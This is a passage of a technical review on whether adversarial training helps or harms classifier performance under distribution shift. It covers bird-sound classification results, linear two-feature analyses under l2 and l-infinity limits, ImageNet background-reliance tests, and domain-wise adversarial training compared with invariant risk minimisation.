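In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings from Xeno-Canto, where most recordings focus on a single bird, and tested them on recordings from stationary devices in seven places. The test recordings were made with different microphones and have different background noise, and several species often call at once.

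The networks receive spectrograms, images of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and adversarial training perturbs these images. Heinrich and colleagues used two networks with the same main structure. ConvNeXt has an ordinary final layer, while AudioProtoPNet compares parts of a spectrogram with learned examples, or prototypes, for each species.

They measured performance by class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, the measure ranks all clips by the network's confidence that the species is present, and the score is high if the clips that contain the species come first. cmAP is the average of these scores over all species, with a maximum of 1. The table also includes an estimate of the size of each shift.

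| Test recordings | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus (Europe) | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
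| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Mean cmAP rose by 0.03 for ConvNeXt and 0.04 for AudioProtoPNet, relative gains of 7.9% and 10.5%. The mean share of clips for which the network's top answer was correct rose less, by one percentage point for ConvNeXt and three for AudioProtoPNet. On the High Sierra Nevada recordings, that share fell from 61% to 53% for ConvNeXt, even though its cmAP rose slightly.

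Heinrich and colleagues trained each configuration five times and tested the run with the lowest validation loss. They do not report how much the test results vary between runs. Still, gains of 0.05 to 0.07 for both networks on two sites, and of at least 0.03 on several others, make it less likely that the overall improvement is due to chance.

Heinrich and colleagues estimated the shifts using a kind of Wasserstein distance. They passed the recordings through Perch v2, a separate bird-sound network, and calculated the Fréchet distance between each species' training and test embeddings. For normal distributions, this equals the squared $W_2$ distance. The embeddings are learned features, but they come from the same network for every model under test.

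Across the seven sites, the gains from adversarial training tended to be larger where the estimated shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A variant that perturbed the inputs to change the network's embeddings, rather than to raise its loss, had smaller gains but a correlation of 0.75. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.79 with so few sites. The pattern is suggestive, but Sapsucker Woods did not fit it, with one of the smallest estimated shifts and one of the largest gains.

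### What caused the improvement?

Standard training was a strong baseline because it used the same preprocessing, loss, optimiser and extensive augmentation as adversarial training. The augmentation included adding background noise, masking parts of the spectrogram and mixing several recordings, so the gain from adversarial training was in addition to any benefit from these ordinary methods. Heinrich and colleagues chose the perturbation size on an eighth site, Powdermill Nature Reserve, which they excluded from the final average.

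However, their adversarial training had four components that the standard baseline lacked. It perturbed the spectrograms, penalised differences between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, perturbed the network's weights in the direction that raised the loss, and added random changes to the weights while searching for input perturbations. No experiment removed these components one at a time.

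The experiment on perturbation size gives a clue. These are the cmAP scores at Powdermill for different $\ell_\infty$ limits, on spectrograms scaled to a standard deviation of about 1:

| Network | Standard | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

About two thirds of the best gain was already present when input perturbations were limited to 0.001, a hundredth of the size used in the main experiment. If large input perturbations were the main cause, most of the gain should have appeared only at larger limits. The weight perturbations could explain much of the gain, because their size was the same at every limit. But input changes of 0.001 still affect these networks, since a ten-step attack of that size lowered the standard ConvNeXt's cmAP at Powdermill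 by about a tenth. The table therefore does not establish which component mattered.

The trained networks were also not very robust. Heinrich and colleagues trained with input changes of up to 0.1, yet attacks of half that size lowered cmAP by more than 80% on average for every network, including the adversarially trained ones. At a size of 0.01, AudioProtoPNet kept roughly a third of its original cmAP after adversarial training and a fifth after standard training. Adversarial training improved performance on shifted recordings, but the networks were not robust to input changes at the training radius, as the theorems of Yi and colleagues require. Testing whether input-robustness itself helped would require training with perturbed weights alone, with perturbed inputs alone and with both, and comparing results over several runs.

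## Can adversarial training make performance under shift worse?

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on a spurious feature, so the model does worse once that feature stops predicting the label. A calculation with two features shows how this happens under an $\ell_2$ limit on the input changes. Experiments on ImageNet networks suggest the same effect, although their lower overall accuracy may explain part of the result. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the effect is weaker and can reverse.

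### Two features and an $\ell_2$ limit

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The core feature $x_1$ always equals $y$. The spurious feature $x_2$ equals $y$ in 95% of inputs and $-y$ in the rest. A model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its loss is $(y-w\cdot x)^2$. Standard training gives $w=(1,0)$, the only weights with zero loss.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction by $w\cdot\delta$. If $\|\delta\|_2\le r$, the change is at most $r\|w\|_2$ in either direction, so the worst perturbation adds that amount to the size of the residual:

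$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+r\|w\|_2\big)^2.$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the general version, in which the dual of the attack norm replaces $\|w\|_2$. Averaged over the two groups of inputs, the adversarial loss is

$$0.95\big(|1-w_1-w_2|+r\|w\|_2\big)^2+0.05\big(|1-w_1+w_2|+r\|w\|_2\big)^2.$$

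At $w=(1,0)$ this equals $r^2$. Now move a small weight $t$ from the core feature to the spurious one, giving $w=(1-t,\,t)$. The residual stays at zero for the 95% of inputs where the features agree and rises to $2t$ for the rest. The norm falls to $\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}\approx1-t$. Ignoring terms in $t^2$, the loss becomes

$$r^2+2rt\,(0.1-r).$$

The move therefore reduces the loss once $r$ exceeds 0.1. Below that limit, no small change in the weights reduces it, and because the loss is convex, $(1,0)$ is the best choice overall.

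The next table gives the best weights for larger limits. The last column is the squared loss on unattacked inputs after a shift that reverses the correlation, so that $x_2$ equals $y$ in only 5% of inputs.

| Limit $r$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Distance to boundary, features agree | Distance to boundary, features disagree | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
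| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the common inputs and towards the rare ones. This makes the common inputs, which are 95% of the data, harder to attack, but it leaves the rare inputs fragile, and they become the majority when the shift reverses the proportions.

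Accuracy does not fall in this example, because the core weight stays larger and so the prediction keeps the correct sign. It would fall if the shifted inputs were also noisy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 on both features, the model trained at $r=0.5$ would misclassify about 5% of the inputs whose features disagree, compared with about 0.04% for the standard model.

### Why an $\ell_\infty$ limit behaves differently

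Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both features by $r$ at once, so the penalty becomes $r(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. Moving weight from the core feature to the other leaves this penalty unchanged but still creates errors on the 5%. The weights $(1,0)$ therefore remain best until $r=1$, where an attack can erase the core feature. For $r>1$, the best weights are zero.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Suppose it takes the values $\pm s$ instead of $\pm1$. A weight of only $t/s$ then contributes as much to the prediction as a weight of $t$ on the core feature, so the switch lowers the penalty. It pays when

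$$r\left(1-\frac1s\right)>0.1.$$

With $s=2$, weight moves to the spurious feature once $r$ exceeds 0.2. With $s$ below about 1.11, the condition would require $r$ above 1, so the spurious feature never gets weight. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the threshold is 0.1 at every scale, because a small second weight adds almost nothing to an $\ell_2$ norm.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the same difference on data from 442 diabetes patients. Training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit set many weights to exactly zero and gave almost the same solutions as the Lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights. Training under an $\ell_2$ limit behaved more like ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and tends to spread weight over related features.

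### The Gaussian version

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study a similar problem with normally distributed features. The label is $Y=X\cdot\theta^{\text{opt}}+W$, where $X$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and $W$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero on all spurious features. If a model uses weights $\theta$, its residual is normal with variance

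$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2.$$

Their theorem gives the expected loss under an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\epsilon$:

$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad\frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The proof expands the squared sum of the residual and the penalty, then uses the fact that the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation.

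Moayeri and colleagues show numerically, not through the theorem itself, that reliance on spurious features rises. They minimised the theorem's formula for two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the spurious share of the squared weights grew with $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it grew only when they scaled up the spurious features.

Their explanation treats training as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses its whole budget on them, which makes the spurious features worth using. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker doesn't face this trade-off because it can perturb every feature by the full budget. Strong $\ell_1$ attacks make all the weights equal, so if 4 of 10 features were core, the spurious features would have 60% of the total weight.

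For one core and one spurious feature, the formula also gives the exact condition under which adversarial training shifts weight to the spurious feature. Let $\rho>0$ be their correlation and $s$ the scale of the spurious feature relative to the core one. Even the weakest $\ell_2$ attack shifts some weight. The threshold of 0.1 disappears because label noise keeps the residuals away from zero. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts weight only if $\rho s>1$. In the earlier example $\rho$ was 0.9, so the scale must again exceed about 1.11.

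Moayeri and colleagues then broke the correlation by adding random noise to the matrix that generates the spurious features. Performance fell more under this shift for models trained adversarially on all five features than for those trained adversarially on the core features alone. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is more realistic for an object and its background than for an object and its colour. It also uses the expected loss, so it leaves out errors caused by training on a finite dataset.

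### Do image networks rely more on backgrounds?

To test the idea on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, published by Salman and colleagues, with standard networks of the same architecture. For both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, there was one adversarially trained network for each of five $\ell_2$ limits from 0.25 to 5 and five $\ell_\infty$ limits from $0.5/255$ to $8/255$.

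Two of the tests use versions of ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes, in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other from a picture of a random class. The drop in accuracy between the versions measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. This drop was larger than the standard network's in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

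The task in the Waterbirds dataset is to classify birds as land birds or water birds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new last layer on each frozen network, then measured accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap between the two accuracies was larger than the standard network's for all ten networks adversarially trained under $\ell_2$ and for six of the ten trained under $\ell_\infty$.

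The $\ell_2$ result is consistent across both tests. The $\ell_\infty$ counts, five and six out of ten, are close to what coin flips would give, although the gaps tended to widen as the limit rose.

A third test added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared how much accuracy fell. As the $\ell_2$ limit rose, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the rest of the picture, both on RIVAL10 (ten classes) and on Salient ImageNet-1M (a thousand classes). The $\ell_\infty$ networks showed this pattern only on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds have a smaller effective scale when there are a thousand classes, but they did not measure this scale.

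They also used ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in people's homes. Across the networks, accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on ImageNet, while accuracy on ObjectNet fell faster. They conclude that adversarial training hurts performance only where a shift breaks spurious correlations.

This comparison is less convincing than the ones with pasted backgrounds because ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, which alter how the object itself looks. It may also be wrong to expect networks to keep a constant fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet. Suppose standard networks with 76% and 56% accuracy on ImageNet scored 36% and 20% on ObjectNet. The fraction would fall from 0.47 to 0.36 without any adversarial training.

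The adversarially trained networks' lower overall accuracy makes all these tests harder to interpret. The ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 was 56.13% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% for the standard one. A less accurate network may rely more on backgrounds, whatever the cause of its lower accuracy. Comparing adversarially trained networks with standard ones of equal accuracy would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

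The strongest effects also occurred at much larger limits than those that helped against corruptions. Yi and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25 on ImageNet. This is the smallest limit in this collection, and the ResNet-50 trained with it still reached 74.14%. Since the gaps grew with the limit, any harm at 0.25 is probably small.

Moayeri and colleagues support the proposed mechanism more directly with a separate experiment. They tinted CIFAR10 pictures so that five classes were mostly red and five mostly green, then used standard training. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack on test pictures with the same tints. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on unperturbed pictures. A spurious feature can therefore make a network harder to attack, so adversarial training may increase the network's reliance on it.

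### When $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce the reliance

Moayeri and colleagues report that $\ell_\infty$ training sometimes made networks rely less on backgrounds than standard training did, and say that their theory cannot explain this result. In their Gaussian model, standard training already gives spurious features zero weight, so $\ell_\infty$ training cannot reduce the network's reliance on them.

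*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a model with a noisy core feature and a spurious feature. Each feature is normally distributed around a positive or negative mean. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label, while the spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label with probability $\zeta$. A standard classifier uses both features because the core feature doesn't perfectly predict the label. The separability $m$ of a feature is its squared mean divided by its variance, so a feature with means of $\pm2$ and a variance of 1 has $m=4$.

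Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the model does. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage procedure. They first train a linear classifier on clean data and move every input one step in the direction that most reduces its margin. They then train a second classifier on the moved inputs and test both on balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

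A simpler classifier shows why an $\ell_\infty$ step can help. It weights each feature by the average of that feature times the label. If both means have size 1 and $\zeta=0.7$, the core feature has weight 1 and the spurious feature has weight $0.7-0.3=0.4$. An $\ell_\infty$ step of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each weight, leaving 0.9 and 0.3, so the spurious feature loses a quarter of its weight and the core feature loses a tenth. An $\ell_2$ step subtracts in proportion to the weights, so their ratio stays the same.

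| Agreement $\zeta$ | Core mean | Spurious mean | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, clean | After $\ell_\infty$ step | After $\ell_2$ step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 | 1.80 |

Wang, Pan and Wang find the same pattern for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with the most accurate linear classifier. When the correlation is moderate, these perturbations improve accuracy on balanced data over a broad range of separabilities. When it is strong, they help only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one, and otherwise they can reduce accuracy. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ limit do not consistently improve accuracy, and they also reduce it when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate.

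Some of their formulas contain errors. The printed formula for accuracy after perturbation is one half plus an error function, so it can reach 150%, and it does not reduce to their clean-data formula when the perturbation is zero. The main evidence is therefore their experiments, in which they trained the classifiers directly. These experiments included ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, and gave similar results.

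All the experiments used linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. The theoretical comparison used perturbations of 0.01 for means between 0.5 and 3, so the changes in accuracy must be small. Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data. Without measuring it, a developer cannot tell in advance whether $\ell_\infty$ training will help or hurt on a given set of photographs.

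### One perturbation for each domain

If training data come from several domains, the differences between them may reveal which features are spurious. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Its practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number $v$ and penalises the squared slope of each domain's risk with respect to $v$ at $v=1$. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the output would lower the risk in that domain, so the classifier is not yet the best one there.

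Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare this penalty with adversarial training. For a small limit $\epsilon$, ordinary adversarial training adds approximately the first of these penalties to the risk, while using one shared perturbation for a whole domain adds the second:

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|,\qquad\epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big\|.$$

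The shared penalty, like the IRMv1 penalty, averages gradients over the domain before measuring their size. Xin and colleagues prove that weighting each gradient in the shared penalty by its input, then squaring the penalty, gives the IRMv1 penalty, apart from constants in the network.

The weighting can determine whether the penalty is zero. Suppose a domain has two one-pixel images, $x=1$ with label $1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$, and the model outputs $x$. Adding the same small brightness to both images raises one loss and lowers the other by the same amount, so the shared penalty is zero. Scaling the output changes both losses in the same direction, and the IRMv1 penalty is about 0.07 with the logistic loss. The two penalties are therefore similar in form, but this does not guarantee that training with shared perturbations finds invariant features.

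Their method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), closely resembles MAT and LDAT. It keeps one perturbation per domain, with no limit on its rank, and Xin and colleagues likewise expect the perturbation to disturb mainly the shared background. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations.

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
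|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% ± 0.3 | 72.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 0.0 | 42.6% ± 0.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 57.9% ± 0.4 | 70.5% ± 0.7 | 82.0% ± 0.2 | 42.6% ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 70.2% ± 0.2 | 73.3% ± 2.1 | 81.1% ± 0.3 | 42.0% ± 1.8 |
| DAT | 68.4% ± 2.0 | 72.6% ± 1.7 | 82.0% ± 0.1 | 42.7% ± 0.7 |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training on Colored MNIST and NICO, the two datasets where a correlation changes, but both differences are within the reported uncertainty. DAT's only large gain is on Colored MNIST. Xin and colleagues chose the training settings for that result by accuracy in the test domain, as with MAT and LDAT. When they used the training domains to choose the settings instead, DAT scored 52.1% and standard training 52.0%. Over six DomainBed datasets, DAT averaged 71.2% and standard training 70.9%.

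They also trained on the ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds from the same class and tested on those with random backgrounds. DAT reached 72.6% accuracy and standard training reached 71.9%. With 4,185 test pictures, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference is weak evidence that DAT removes reliance on backgrounds.

### Why the Wasserstein bounds still hold

This harm does not contradict the bounds on worst-case risk, because reversing a correlation moves most inputs far beyond the radius the bounds cover. In the two-feature example, the reversal raises the share of inputs whose features disagree from 5% to 95%, so 90% of the mass must move a distance of 2. The reversed distribution is therefore at a $W_\infty$ distance of 2 and a $W_2$ distance of $\sqrt{0.9\times2^2}\approx1.90$ from the training distribution. Both distances are well above the limit of 0.5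 used to train the model with the large spurious weight.

If each input keeps its label when it moves, adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss inside the $W_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 from 0.25 with the standard weights to about 0.19. Even a change in agreement from 95% to 94% lies outside this ball, because some inputs would have to move by 2.

A $W_2$ ball of the same radius does contain small changes in the correlation. Up to $0.5^2/2^2=6.25\%$ of the mass can move a distance of 2, so the share of disagreeing inputs could rise to 11.25%. On that distribution the adversarially trained model has a loss of about 0.04, while the standard model still has zero loss. This is also compatible with a bound, since a worst-case bound does not determine which model has the lower loss on a single distribution.

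The distances are also large for photographs. If a new background changes half the values of a $224\times224$ colour picture by 0.2 each, the $\ell_2$ distance is about 55, eleven times the largest perturbation limit used to train the networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested.

As with the letters C and O, a larger radius would not solve the problem. In the two-feature example, the best weights under an $\ell_2$ limit are all zero once $r$ reaches about 1.35, well before the ball includes the distribution with the spurious feature reversed. A $W_\infty$ ball of radius 2 would include that distribution, but also one with the core feature reversed and every label unchanged. Both are equally far away, so no radius can include one and exclude the other.
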